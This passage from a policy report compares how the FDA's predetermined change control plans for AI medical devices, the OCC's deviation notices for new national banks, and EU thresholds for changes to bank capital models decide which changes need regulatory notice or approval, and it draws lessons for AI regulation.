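The first part lists each change the maker intends to make and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The list must state whether the software will update itself or a person will approve each update, how often updates will come, and whether every customer gets the same version. For instance, a hospital could get a model adjusted to its own patients if the plan explains which local conditions justify the adjustment.

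The 2024 edition gives three broad types of suitable change: retraining to improve measured performance, adding new sources of input such as another make of scanner, and making some changes in use, such as tuning the device for a particular group within the population it already serves.

The FDA is willing to consider plans for software that updates itself, and it suggests that makers limit how far these updates can go. The AI Act's exemption for learning systems also covers this kind of software.

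#### The modification protocol

The second part explains how the maker will carry out each change, including where new data will come from and how it will retrain the model, test the result, release the update and tell users. The protocol sets the acceptance criteria for every test in advance.

The maker has to keep the test data away from the people developing the model. It also has to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Comparison with the original catches slow decline, as the last-cleared baseline does. Comparison with the last version catches the loss of earlier improvements. For example, if sensitivity has climbed from 90% to 95% over several updates and the next update lowers it to 90.5%, the device is still better than the original but 4.5 percentage points less sensitive than the version hospitals were using.

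#### The impact assessment

In the third part, the maker weighs the benefits and risks. It compares the device after each individual modification with the unmodified device, and explains how the planned tests will keep the device safe and effective. It must then discuss how making one modification affects another, and "describe the cumulative impact of implementing all modifications".

This requirement is unusual among rules about change because the firm must assess its changes together before making any of them. It can do this only for changes on the list. A plan with two modifications has one combination to assess, while a plan with ten has 1,013 combinations of two or more, which may be one reason the FDA wants the lists short.

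### What a plan can't cover

By law, a change under a plan must stay within the device's intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA also expects most changes to the indications for use (the conditions and patients that a device is for) to fall outside a plan, saying they would be difficult to assess in advance. It allows exceptions, such as naming an additional device that the software can work with. Baumhardt (2025), a specialist in device regulation, sees some flexibility here, with the FDA deciding case by case.

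Hypothetical cases in the 2024 edition show how strictly the FDA limits the changes a plan can cover. In one, the maker of an intensive-care alarm retrains its model under a plan and finds that the new version can predict a patient's decline before it begins. The maker can't add that claim without a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another, the maker of an ultrasound tool authorised for the shoulders of adults and children retrains it and wants the label to state that it now works better for a subset of children. That claim also needs a new submission, although the tool was already authorised for children.

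*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* likewise says that, under the current guidance, a plan doesn't give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. A firm that wants to switch to whichever language model is newest would have to describe the change narrowly enough for the FDA to judge it beforehand. This is a stricter requirement than the AI Act's, which uses the word "foreseen".

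### When a test fails or the plan needs changing

If a new version misses the acceptance criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record it and leave that modification out. The maker may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the specifics of the plan, as would presumably be the case with a corrupted file. This exception needs close scrutiny, because a maker that keeps finding reasons to retest could eventually pass by luck.

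A maker that departs from the protocol can't rely on its authorised plan, even if the changed device passes its tests. In one of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan lists this change, but the company has to use a different reference standard (the yardstick for what counts as a correct answer) from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new submission. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), summarising the current guidance, explains that the authorised plan becomes part of the device description and that the maker must implement updates exactly as specified.

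A device that deviates from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the statute, and the FDA may seek a seizure or an injunction.

Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too, since a looser plan could affect safety as much as a change to the device. The FDA intends to focus its review on the changes to the plan, and recommends that makers submit a copy with those changes marked. The maker of a 510(k) device may be able to use a simpler submission, called a "special 510(k)", if well-established methods exist for evaluating the changes.

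### An X-ray tool with a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices analyzes chest X-rays of hospital patients and flags those where a feeding tube may be in the wrong place, so that a radiologist looks at them sooner. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the device to catch more misplaced tubes and to extend it to more makes of X-ray machine. The FDA leaves the plan's numbers blank, so the ones below are invented.

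The original tool flags 90% of misplaced tubes (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 85% of well-placed tubes unflagged (its specificity). The protocol sets these limits for any new make of machine:

- sensitivity of at least 87% and specificity of at least 82%, in each case at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, the range that allows for chance in a sample
- on the old machines, sensitivity no more than 2 points below either the original or the latest version

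The firm then develops three updates.

| Update | Test result | In the plan? | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained for a third maker's machines | Flags 455 of 500 misplaced tubes (91%, lower end 88%) and passes 1,290 of 1,500 well-placed ones (86%, lower end 84%); loses 0.5 points of sensitivity on old machines | Yes | Releases it, updates the labelling and files a record |
| Retrained for a portable machine | Flags 180 of 200 misplaced tubes (90%, lower end 85%) | Yes, but it fails | Records the failure and holds the update back |
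| Also detects a collapsed lung | Finds 92% of cases | No | Submits a new 510(k) |

The portable machine fails even though its 90% equals the original tool's result. With only 200 images of misplaced tubes, the firm can't rule out a true figure of 85%. Setting the limit on the lower end of the interval, rather than on the percentage itself, makes it harder to pass with a small test.

The collapsed-lung detector has the best headline figure of the three, but it still needs a 510(k) because the plan doesn't list that function and so contains no test for it. No one has agreed in advance how many missed collapsed lungs would be acceptable, and the right number might be quite different from the one for feeding tubes. In its own version of this case, the FDA also requires a 510(k).

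The impact assessment would have to consider the two planned changes together. Suppose that retraining the model to catch more misplaced tubes causes more false alarms, lowering specificity from 85% to 83%, and that noisier images from a new make of machine would also lower it from 85% to 83%. Each change alone stays above the 82% limit. If the effects add up, the two together lower specificity to 81%, below the limit, and false alarms could increase further if the more sensitive model handles noise poorly. The firm can deal with this by repeating the specificity test on every make of machine after each retraining.

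The firm sends the FDA nothing when it releases the first update, because the agency gave its permission when it authorised the plan. If the firm later files another 510(k), it must summarise the changes it has made under the plan, but the FDA doesn't intend to review their adequacy again. The changes then become part of the next baseline because of the firm's own test results.

Under a limit set by Congress, another maker that uses the tool as a predicate must compare its own device with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later 510(k).

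### How many devices have a plan, and what the public can see

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024. Of these, 28 (16.7%) had a plan for changes agreed in advance. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices, 4 were neurology devices and 3 were anaesthesiology devices. US manufacturers made 17 of the 28.

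That figure covers one year's authorisations. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* puts the total number of authorised AI devices at 1,357 by 5 December 2025, and *AEGIS* puts it above 1,500 by June 2026. The share of all authorised AI devices with a plan is probably lower than one in six, because the FDA had authorised hundreds of them before section 515C existed. The share may have risen among newer devices since the guidance came out.

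One would expect plans to catch on in imaging, because a radiology firm can collect scans from a new machine, have specialists label them and measure the error rate. The FDA's examples favour changes that can be tested this way. Carvalho and colleagues describe the plan for Clarius OB AI, software for obstetric ultrasound. The device's public summary lists four planned modifications, with tests and an impact assessment.

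At least one firm has described an update in some detail. Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it through De Novo, along with a plan for future changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the same preset targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. Before release, they also checked that the new version was no worse than the previous one in individual subgroups.

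The FDA recommends that the public summary of a device with a plan include the planned modifications, the testing methods, the performance each update must reach, and how users will learn of changes. Firms may leave out trade secrets. The labelling should disclose that the device has a plan and describe the updates the firm has made. Many devices must also carry a new identifier when there is a new version or model, which helps a hospital tell which one it has.

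But public summaries of AI devices often omit basic details about testing and patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a sample size in the summaries of 323 of 691 devices (46.7%) and demographic characteristics in 31 (4.5%). These figures cover AI devices generally, up to 2023. The study of 2024 devices found more detail, with 77 of 168 summaries (45.8%) giving patients' sex or their race and ethnicity. The gaps still matter for plans, because an outsider can learn little from a limit such as "no more than 2 points below the original" if the summary doesn't include how well the firm tested the original or on how many patients.

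All these counts are of plans, and a firm doesn't have to report each update it makes under one. Outsiders therefore can't easily find out how often firms use their plans, or how many updates failed the tests and were never released.

### Tests chosen before the change exists

The main criticism of plans for changes agreed in advance is that the FDA approves the tests before anyone has built the modified device, so the acceptance criteria can cover only the failures that the manufacturer anticipated.

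The danger is greatest for software that writes text. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that drafts doctors' notes and leaves out that the patient should seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Many firms now use a second AI model, a "judge", to grade such notes against a list of criteria. If the list doesn't include follow-up instructions, a note that omits them can pass. Adding the criterion may not help much, because across eight designs, AI judges did little better than chance at telling an intact note from the same note with a fact removed.

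A judge's results are also easily changed. In an audit that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A pass mark agreed with the FDA in advance means little if the firm can reword those instructions or the judge's supplier can update the underlying model. A plan that relies on a judge would need to keep the judge's instructions and model fixed, and perhaps list changes to either as modifications in their own right.

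The same paper describes a problem that also affects image-reading tools. Sealed test cases stop being independent once developers use the results to guide revisions. If the X-ray firm tests twelve candidate versions on the same 2,000 images and releases the best, it has partly selected for luck on those images. Rotating some of the cases doesn't necessarily prevent this. Abou Mrad and colleagues want release decisions to rest on cases that played no part in choosing the candidate, or on a protocol that limits what developers learn from repeated tests. In its 2024 edition, the FDA asks makers how they will prevent such leakage if they reuse test data, but leaves the method to them. A plan could specify one of the existing statistical methods for controlling repeated updates.

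An update can meet every accuracy limit in its plan without anyone knowing whether that kind of accuracy helps patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found very few devices with evidence that patients fared better. This lack of evidence dates back at least to the original clearance, and a new 510(k) for each update wouldn't fix it.

The FDA has responded to the criticism mostly by keeping plans narrow. It wants few modifications, each specific and testable, and it excludes most new indications because it can't judge them ahead of time. It will accept a broader set of changes if the maker commits to more comprehensive testing. The agency also expects makers to monitor the device after each update, and asks whether they have a plan for rolling an update back.

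This answer is convincing for the X-ray tool. Specialists can supply the correct answer for every image, the new machine produces the same kind of picture as the old one, and a reviewer who had the finished update would probably run much the same tests. Fixing the tests early in a protocol also prevents a firm from looking at its results and then picking the measure that makes them look best.

The case for agreeing changes in advance is much less convincing for a generative product such as the urgent-care software, where a new language model may fail in ways that the old one never did. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) judges the FDA's regime adequate for current devices because most use fixed algorithms whose logic an examiner can inspect, but leaves open whether it would remain adequate for devices whose outputs are hard to validate. When that paper appeared in April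 2026, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device. Until there is a reliable way to test open-ended medical text, the FDA would be approving something it has no good means of judging if it agreed to a plan that let a firm replace the underlying model.

A device can also get worse without any update, because the patients or the equipment around it change. *AEGIS* points out that most authorised AI devices are locked, and that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual decline because it isn't a reportable event. Such decline doesn't trigger the 510(k) test either, because the maker has changed nothing. A plan agreed in advance can make observed data drift the trigger for retraining. Under section 515C, the FDA can also require notice when a device doesn't work as its plan intended, but this power covers only devices that have a plan.

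## When a bank must tell its supervisor that it is departing from its plan

A new national bank in the United States that wants to depart significantly from its business plan must first notify its supervisor, the OCC, and wait for an answer. The bank compares a proposed change with its own plan, whereas a device maker compares each change with a product that the FDA has already cleared.

### How a business plan becomes binding

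Anyone who wants to open a national bank has to give the OCC a business plan. Under the OCC's current licensing manual, *Charters* (2021), the plan covers three years, or longer if the bank expects to take longer to become stably profitable. It contains financial projections, an analysis of risks and an alternative strategy in case growth, costs or interest rates differ greatly from the projections.

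When the OCC approves the bank, it attaches a written condition that the bank may not deviate significantly from the plan without the agency's consent. The OCC can enforce this condition under 12 USC 1818, the statute that federal banking agencies use to discipline banks. It can therefore penalise a bank for starting a new line of business that is legal for banks in general.

The baseline therefore differs from bank to bank. A bank whose approved plan includes credit cards can issue them without asking its supervisor, while a bank that opened to lend to small businesses has to ask first.

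The OCC imposes the condition because new banks are fragile, especially in a downturn, and it wants to examine added risks before a bank takes them on. The condition normally lasts for at least the first three years of operation, after which the agency considers whether to remove it. Under its 2003 policy, the OCC can also impose the condition on a bank that merges or converts from another type of charter, for example if the bank's finances are weak or its owners plan large changes.

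### What counts as a significant deviation

Under the 2003 policy, a bank that has already opened deviates significantly if there is a "material variance" from its plan or its operations. The current manual adds a second category, which covers moving into a different market or offering products, services or activities that the approved plan didn't include. Read literally, this addition covers even a trivial new product, because it isn't limited to "material" changes. The manual's examples are less strict, and refer to new programmes that raise the bank's risk.

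| Kind of change | Example from the manual |
|---|---|
| Projected growth | Planning significant growth in one product |
| Strategy | Turning from small-business loans to large commercial property projects |
| Lines of business | Starting subprime loans, car loans or credit cards |
| Funding | Replacing core deposits with brokered ones, which come through intermediaries |
| Scope of activities | Entering new, untested markets |
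| Stock benefit plans | Introducing a plan that the OCC did not review before the bank opened |
| Affiliates | Relying heavily on a parent company for funding or back-office work |

None of these examples includes a numerical threshold, whereas European supervisors set percentage thresholds for changes to banks' capital models. Examples also go out of date, and the current list no longer includes one from 2003, setting up internet banking that lets customers make transactions.

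A new owner or chief executive isn't a significant deviation, because other rules already require notice of those changes. If the bank has to file an application for a change, it doesn't need to send a separate notice.

### Sixty days' notice and a written answer

The bank must give 60 days' notice, but the condition sets no deadline for the OCC's reply. The supervisory office considers whether the deviation would significantly raise the bank's risk, measured by the possible effect on earnings and capital. The OCC accepts that some deviations are prudent, for instance when the local market has changed.

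The test for whether a bank must report a change therefore differs from the test the OCC uses to reach its decision. A bank has to report a material departure even if it believes the new course is safer, and the OCC then judges the risk. Under the FDA's 510(k) rule, the manufacturer assesses the risk itself before deciding whether to file. The bank also screens its own changes, but it has to decide only whether it is materially departing from the plan it wrote.

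The OCC can reply with a no-objection, a no-objection subject to conditions, or an objection. It must publish any conditions, which are enforceable in the same way as the original condition. The manual has no instruction to publish objections or unconditional no-objections, so outsiders may see only some of the decisions that determine what counts as "material".

If examiners discover a deviation that the bank didn't clear beforehand, the OCC will at least cite a violation. It can also impose fines or take other enforcement action, depending on how serious it considers the deviation.

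Banks insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) may have a parallel duty under the terms of that insurance. One FDIC order, *Deposit Insurance Approval Order*, requires a bank to stay within its business plan and to obtain a non-objection from its main federal regulator before any "major deviation or material change" in its first three years.

### Operating agreements

Sometimes the OCC can't set the baseline when it approves a bank, because nobody yet knows what the bank will do. Porticoes National Bank's organisers, for example, wanted it to buy failed banks from the FDIC, so its size and activities would depend on which bank it bought.

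The OCC's conditional approval letter, *Application to charter Porticoes National Bank* (2023), required business plans in stages. The organisers had already supplied a preliminary plan. Before bidding for a failed bank, they would have to submit another, focused on the first 60 days after the purchase. Within three business days of completing the purchase and opening, the new bank would have to sign an operating agreement with the OCC, setting out how it would run. The agreement would require a full business plan and the OCC's non-objection to it. After that, the bank would have to give the OCC prior notice of any significant deviation from the full plan and obtain a separate non-objection.

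An operating agreement can also make other decisions depend on the plan. Anchorage Digital Bank, a crypto custodian, received conditional approval to become a national bank in January 2021. Its agreement with the OCC (2021) allowed it to pay a dividend only if it was complying with its business plan, would still comply afterwards, and had the agency's non-objection. The agreement lasted longer than the usual three years. The OCC's *Termination of Operating Agreement* (2026) released Anchorage in February 2026, after the agency found that the bank complied with all ten articles that required action.

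### Growth that nobody planned

The hardest cases involve a bank that does what it said it would do, but on a larger scale. Suppose an approved plan forecasts $200 million of small-business loans by the end of the second year, and the bank's total lending reaches $300 million. (The figures are invented.)

| Reason for the extra $100 million | 2003 policy | Current manual |
|---|---|---|
| More small businesses applied than expected | Not a deviation | May or may not be a deviation |
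| The board adopted a new plan to lend much more | Deviation | Deviation |
| The bank launched car loans that the plan didn't mention | Deviation | Deviation |

The two texts agree that a difference in financial performance alone isn't a significant deviation, although its cause may be. They differ on unexpected growth, in the first row. Under the 2003 policy, such growth "by itself, does not qualify". Under the manual, it may or may not qualify "depending on the type of growth", but the manual doesn't explain which types do. The manual's wording dates from 2016 or earlier, because a bank quoted it from that year's edition in an appeal.

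The 2003 wording is probably the better rule for notification, since a bank can tell in advance whether it applies. The newer wording has some merit, because fast growth can strain a bank's capital and controls whether or not anyone intended it, and a bank that approves its own loans can usually slow down. But a duty to give 60 days' notice makes little sense for an event the bank didn't foresee. The notification rule also doesn't need to cover unplanned growth, because OCC examiners can respond to it even when it isn't a deviation. They might conclude, for example, that the bank's risk controls are no longer adequate and that the board must attend to them.

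### The 2018 appeal

The bank that quoted the manual was losing money and already under an enforcement action. Examiners had accused it of deviating from its approved plan by offering a new deposit product and by adopting an updated plan with much faster growth. It appealed to the OCC's ombudsman, who hears banks' complaints about their examiners. The OCC's decision, *Appeal of Composite and Management Ratings, Violations of Law, and Other Material* (2018), doesn't name the bank.

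The deposit product paid a higher rate of interest. The bank argued that temporarily offering attractive rates is a normal way to win customers, and that nothing in its plan limited the board's freedom to set rates. The ombudsman agreed, because the approved plan discussed the product but set no pricing strategy the bank had to follow, and its projections didn't break deposits down by product. The plan's only restriction concerned brokered deposits, which were not at issue. Total interest-bearing deposits didn't differ significantly from the projections. The ombudsman told the examiners to delete the violation and reminded the bank to manage the product's risks.

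The bank lost on the question of growth. Its updated plan projected significant increases in mortgage banking and in lending generally. The bank argued that it was selling traditional products in the same markets, that it had raised capital to support the growth, and that the manual excludes deviations that involve only financial performance.

The ombudsman replied that the examiners had relied on projections, not on performance. Factors outside a bank's control can affect its results, but its projections show what it intends to do. A bank that intends to grow much faster can report this before acting, and the condition is meant to let the OCC examine the risk at that point.

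On appeal, the ombudsman found that the growth in total deposits projected in the updated plan was another significant deviation, which the examiners hadn't listed. The deposits the bank had already collected were within the old plan, but the amount it now planned to collect was not. The bank had put the new plan into effect without a non-objection, and it had to submit the missing information for all three kinds of growth.

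Most of the remaining complaints failed too. The ombudsman upheld the bank's overall rating and its management rating, both 3 on a scale where 5 is worst. The bank's failure to recognise its deviations counted against its management. The ombudsman also upheld the bank's special capital requirement, the criticism of its credit controls and a violation of the rules on severance payments to executives, but not the examiners' suggestion that the bank had tried to evade those rules.

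The distinction between plans and results is sensible, but it becomes harder to apply over time. This bank's condition required it to update its plan every year to cover the next three years. If a bank grows unexpectedly in its first year, it has to forecast its second from the new, higher level, so the unplanned growth becomes part of what it intends. Unplanned growth may therefore be exempt from the duty to notify only until the next annual plan.

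The deposit ruling also gives banks a reason to write vague plans, because the bank won partly because of what its plan left out. If the plan had set a maximum interest rate, the bank would have found the same product much harder to defend.

### More specific plans in newer charters

The OCC has since moved towards more detailed baselines. Its *Filing Decision Process* (2026), a bulletin from June, warns that the agency may return an application if the organisers haven't defined all products and services "with particularity", including how each will operate. More banks will write such plans, since the OCC (2026) received 40 applications for new banks in 18 months, compared with an average of fewer than four a year from 2011 through 2014.

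Recent charters also define part of the trigger more exactly. In October 2025 the OCC conditionally approved Erebor Bank, which planned to serve technology companies and very wealthy users of virtual currencies. The approval letter, *Application to Charter Erebor Bank, National Association, Columbus, Ohio (Proposed)* (2025), repeats the 60-day condition and adds that changes to the risk and operating limits in the business plan count as material deviations. Those limits include the ones meant to keep the bank's balance sheet highly liquid.

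The OCC's *Application to Charter National Digital Trust Company, Seattle, Washington (Proposed)* (February 2026) uses nearly the same wording for a crypto trust bank. In both letters, the condition applies while the organisers are setting up the bank and for its first three years of operation.

This makes it much easier to tell when notice is required. If a plan caps exposure to one borrower at 10% of capital, the bank knows that raising the cap to 12% requires notice. But read literally, the clause covers any change to a limit, so lowering the cap to 8% would also require 60 days' notice and a wait. The OCC could avoid this by exempting changes that only tighten a limit.

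### The crypto notices that regulators withdrew

For a few years, US regulators also required banks to give notice of crypto activities, whatever their plans contained. In November 2021 the OCC told banks to obtain a written non-objection before starting certain activities, such as holding customers' crypto-assets or using stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value) for payments. In 2022 the FDIC and the Federal Reserve asked the banks they supervise for advance notice. These requirements applied to both new and established banks.

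The regulators argued that crypto-assets were new and could threaten banks' soundness, consumers and financial stability. Supervisors wanted to see a bank's controls before the bank took the risk. All three agencies withdrew the requirements in March and April 2025. Rodney Hood, then acting head of the OCC, wanted to reduce the burden on banks and treat their activities consistently regardless of the technology. The Federal Reserve said it would monitor crypto through normal supervision instead.

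The FDIC's experience provides the best argument for withdrawal, because it shows how a notice requirement without a deadline for review can act as a ban that was never formally adopted. In 2023 the agency's inspector general found that it had set no expected timeframe for reviewing the notices and hadn't told banks what would mark the end of a review. Travis Hill, then the FDIC's acting chairman, said in February 2025 that banks had faced months of silence, repeated questions and instructions to pause.

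A deadline and published criteria would have dealt with much of this complaint and still let supervisors see a risky activity before it began, so the complaint isn't a conclusive argument against prior notice. The OCC's condition for new banks, which still applies, also sets no deadline for an answer. An established bank can now begin holding crypto-assets without special notice, but a new bank whose plan doesn't mention this activity must wait for a non-objection.

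### What an AI regulator could borrow

The tailored baseline is the most useful part of the method for AI. The firm with urgent-care software could submit a plan that names its patient groups, its sources of medical advice and the largest share of urgent cases the software may miss. It could then ship its fortnightly updates without notifying the regulator, as long as they stayed within the plan. Extending the service to children, or raising the permitted share of missed cases, would require notice. The regulator wouldn't need one definition of "significant" that suited both this firm and a company that trains general-purpose models.

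The OCC's *Rules, Policies, and Procedures for Corporate Activities* (eCFR) also encour
age anyone with a novel or complex proposal to meet with the regulator while still developing it. An AI firm could use such a meeting to find out which future changes worry the regulator before spending money on them.

But the method relies heavily on discretion. Banks can ask the OCC's examiners, who know each bank, whether a change is material. An AI regulator with few staff would have to offer the same vague standard without the conversations that make it workable. The law firm Davis Polk reports in *OCC clarifies scope of activities permissible for national trust banks* that the OCC also declined to define by rule what trust banks may do and will decide case by case.

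Confidentiality makes that discretion hard to check. Applicants can ask the OCC to withhold parts of their filings, and four of the six commenters on National Digital Trust Company's application complained of too little information or time. The OCC replied that it had followed its procedures and that the commenters had still submitted "voluminous comments". Anchorage's operating agreement was public, but Hunton's *OCC Charters the First National Crypto Bank* notes that some other conditions were not. An AI company would have good reasons to keep a development plan secret from competitors. The regulator could still publish anonymous summaries of its decisions, much as the OCC did with the 2018 appeal, so that other firms could learn which departures from a plan they must report.

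The distinction between plans and results works less well for AI. A bank's most important changes usually begin with a decision, but an AI developer may train a model to write better software and later find that it is also much better at breaking into computers. A duty to report only planned departures would not cover that unexpected improvement.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses giving supervisory authorities enforcement powers and licensing the most capable AI models, and it cites banking among the industries that already use licences. It calls for developers to repeat their risk assessments when significant information about a model's capabilities emerges after release. That trigger depends on what the developer learns, so it can apply even when the model hasn't changed.

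*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies rather than individual models. It suggests triggers such as a company's annual spending on AI research and development. Spending can determine which companies a regulator supervises, but the regulator would still need another rule for which changes those companies must report.

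The three-year limit would also need rethinking. The OCC can relax its condition once a bank is stable and profitable, because much of the danger comes from the bank being new. An AI developer's later models may be more dangerous than its first, so experience and profits alone would be poor reasons to stop requiring notice.

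## How European banks sort changes to their capital models by size

The OCC leaves "material" to judgement, but EU law sets percentage thresholds for changes to the models banks use to calculate their capital requirements. With its supervisor's permission, a bank may use its own model to estimate how likely borrowers are to default and how much it would lose if they did. Those estimates determine its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more, and the bank must hold capital in proportion to that total.

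So a bank that alters its model can lower its own capital requirement without making a single loan safer.

### Three tiers

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* sorts changes to "rating systems" into tiers. A rating system is the model for one type of lending, such as mortgages, together with the data, methods and controls behind it. A change falls into a tier if it appears on a list or lowers risk-weighted assets by a set percentage.

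| What the bank must do | Listed changes include | Fall in risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Get approval before using the changed model | A new modelling approach for grading borrowers; a change in the definition of default; a fundamentally new method of estimating defaults or losses; use of the model in another business unit | 1.5% of the whole banking group's total for credit risk, or 15% of the rating system's total |
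| Notify the supervisor at least two months beforehand | A different number of rating grades; new data sources; new rules for overriding a rating; use of the model for fewer loans | 5% of the rating system's total |
| Report afterwards, at least once a year | Everything else | Any smaller fall, or none |

A listed change needs approval even if it leaves the bank's capital requirement unchanged. Some entries on the list leave room for judgment. New rating criteria, for example, need approval only if they significantly alter the ranking of borrowers or their spread across grades, and each bank defines "significant" for itself. A bank that is unsure how to classify a change must choose the highest tier that might apply.

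During the two-month notice period, the supervisor can object that the bank has put the change in too low a tier. Banks can make bottom-tier changes without waiting but must still report them, whereas the FDA lets device makers keep the equivalent records in their own files. The European Commission reasoned in the regulation's recitals that supervisors didn't need to know of minor changes in advance and that banks would find it cheaper to report them in batches.

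### A change worth €1.2 billion

Suppose a banking group has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit risk, including €20 billion from its mortgage rating system. It makes a change that is on neither list and lowers the mortgage figure by €1.2 billion. At the basic minimum requirement of 8%, that would free €96 million of capital.

- Share of the group's total: 1.2 ÷ 100 = 1.2%, below the 1.5% limit
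- Share of the mortgage system's total: 1.2 ÷ 20 = 6%, below 15% but above 5%

The bank must therefore give two months' notice, but it doesn't need approval. Other changes at the same bank would come out differently:

| Rating system | Before the change | Fall | Share of group | Share of system | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | €20bn | €0.8bn | 0.8% | 4% | Report afterwards |
| Mortgages | €20bn | €1.6bn | 1.6% | 8% | Approval |
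| Credit cards | €2bn | €0.32bn | 0.32% | 16% | Approval |

The credit card change hardly affects the group's total, but it makes one model much more lenient, which is why the regulation also has a test for each rating system. The group test is stricter for a system that accounts for over a tenth of the group's total, because a change to it reaches 1.5% of the group's total before it reaches 15% of the system's. If the system accounts for 30% or more, the 5% test is redundant, because a 5% fall in the system's total lowers the group's by at least 1.5% and so already needs approval.

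The bank has to calculate both figures for the same loans on the same date. Otherwise a bank that sold its riskiest mortgages between the two calculations would seem to have loosened its model. Using the same loans also keeps new lending from affecting the result, which avoids most of the argument about growth in the OCC appeal.

### A revision that keeps the percentages

In March 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, proposed a revision. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) would adapt the regulation to the EU's newer capital rules, but the European Commission must endorse the draft before it can take effect. In June, the EBA's page tracking the file, *Regulatory Technical Standards on the conditions for assessing the materiality of extensions*, listed it as not yet applicable.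 As of July, the regulation had last been amended in 2015.

The draft keeps the 1.5%, 15% and 5% tests for changes to a rating system. It mainly shortens the list of changes that need approval whatever their effect on capital, leaving fundamental redesigns, fundamentally new ways of quantifying risk and major changes to the definition of default. Replacing a simple linear model with a neural network would still need approval. Most of the changes taken off the list would need only prior notice unless they reached one of the percentages.

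The EBA kept the list because it estimated that relying on percentages alone would have cut the number of changes needing approval by about 70%, which it considered too large a reduction. A redesigned model may give much the same results as the old one today but very different results in a recession, so the fall in risk-weighted assets on one date can be a poor guide to how much the model has changed.

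The EBA also considered a shorter list with lower percentages, but expected this to flag mostly changes that didn't merit a supervisor's attention. Banks suggested requiring approval only if a change was both on the list and reached a percentage threshold. The EBA rejected that too, because a change that caused a large fall in risk-weighted assets would then not need approval if it wasn't on the list.

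### Why rises don't count

A supervisor fears that a bank will hold too little capital. A model change that raises risk-weighted assets makes the bank hold more, so the percentage tests ignore it. Banks also have an obvious motive to understate their risks and much less reason to overstate them. If a bank discovers that its mortgage model is too optimistic, the correction can't trigger a percentage test, however large it is. (It may still need approval because it's on the list. The list applies in both directions.)

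For models of trading losses, by contrast, a change can need approval whether it raises or lowers the risk figure. The regulation doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that trading positions change constantly, so an adjustment that raises the figure one week could lower it the next. The bank has to run the comparison for up to 15 business days and use the largest difference. The Commission's recitals describe loan portfolios as relatively stable, so one date is enough for credit models.

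The EBA's draft adds a test based on an increase in risk-weighted assets. When a bank extends a rating system to loans the system didn't previously cover, it needs approval if the new loans' risk-weighted assets equal at least 15% of the system's existing total. For the mortgage system, which has €20 billion of risk-weighted assets, the threshold is €3 billion. The concern is that the model will grade unfamiliar borrowers badly, and the damage grows with the number of loans it grades. Some banks objected that an extension could sharply reduce risk-weighted assets without triggering this test. The EBA replied that the 1.5% group test covers that risk.

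In all these cases, the threshold is based on the kind of change that could cause harm. A rule that counted every change in risk-weighted assets equally would be simpler, but it would delay a bank's corrections to its models as readily as its attempts to hold less capital.

### Splitting a change, and changes that merely add up

Under Article 3(3), a material change "shall not be split into several changes or extensions of lower materiality". A bank therefore may not avoid approval for the €1.6 billion mortgage change by introducing it in two stages of €0.8 billion each and reporting both afterwards.

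The rule covers a change that a bank deliberately splits up, because there was one change to begin with. It is much less clear whether the rule covers separate changes that happen to have effects in the same direction. Suppose a bank makes four unrelated changes to its mortgage system over 18 months, none of them on a list, and each lowers the system's risk-weighted assets by 4%. Together they reduce those assets from €20 billion to about €17 billion. The reduction is 15.1% of the system's original figure and 3% of the group's, which is twice the group limit, yet each change belongs in the bottom tier.

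This happens because the bank compares each change with the model as it stood immediately before. The FDA's comparison with the last cleared version would have revealed the drift. A supervisor can add up the changes from the annual reports and can intervene at any time, but by then the bank may already be holding less capital.

The EBA's draft is more specific about what counts as one change. A bank would have to assess modifications to a rating system together if they were of the same nature or made at the same time. For example, a new way of estimating what the bank recovers from collateral would count as one change even if the bank applied it to houses first and offices later. Unrelated modifications made at different times would still be assessed separately.

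The draft also has some gaps. If a change of one kind takes more than a year to introduce, the bank may split it into parts under a phased plan, notify the supervisor of the plan, and test each part separately against the thresholds. A change that affects several rating systems also counts separately for each. Suppose one change lowers risk-weighted assets by €1 billion in each of three €20 billion systems. Each fall is 5% of the system's risk-weighted assets and 1% of the group's, so the bank must give notice but doesn't need approval, even though the group's total has fallen by 3%. The EBA chose this method mainly because it is simpler for banks.

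Counting changes together can even remove the need for approval. If the bank makes two changes to the mortgage system at once, one lowering its total by €1.8 billion and the other raising it by €0.4 billion, the combined fall is €1.4 billion. On a plain reading of the draft, that requires only notice, although the first change alone would have needed approval. The bank would at least have to show the supervisor the effect of each change.

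### Too many changes at the top

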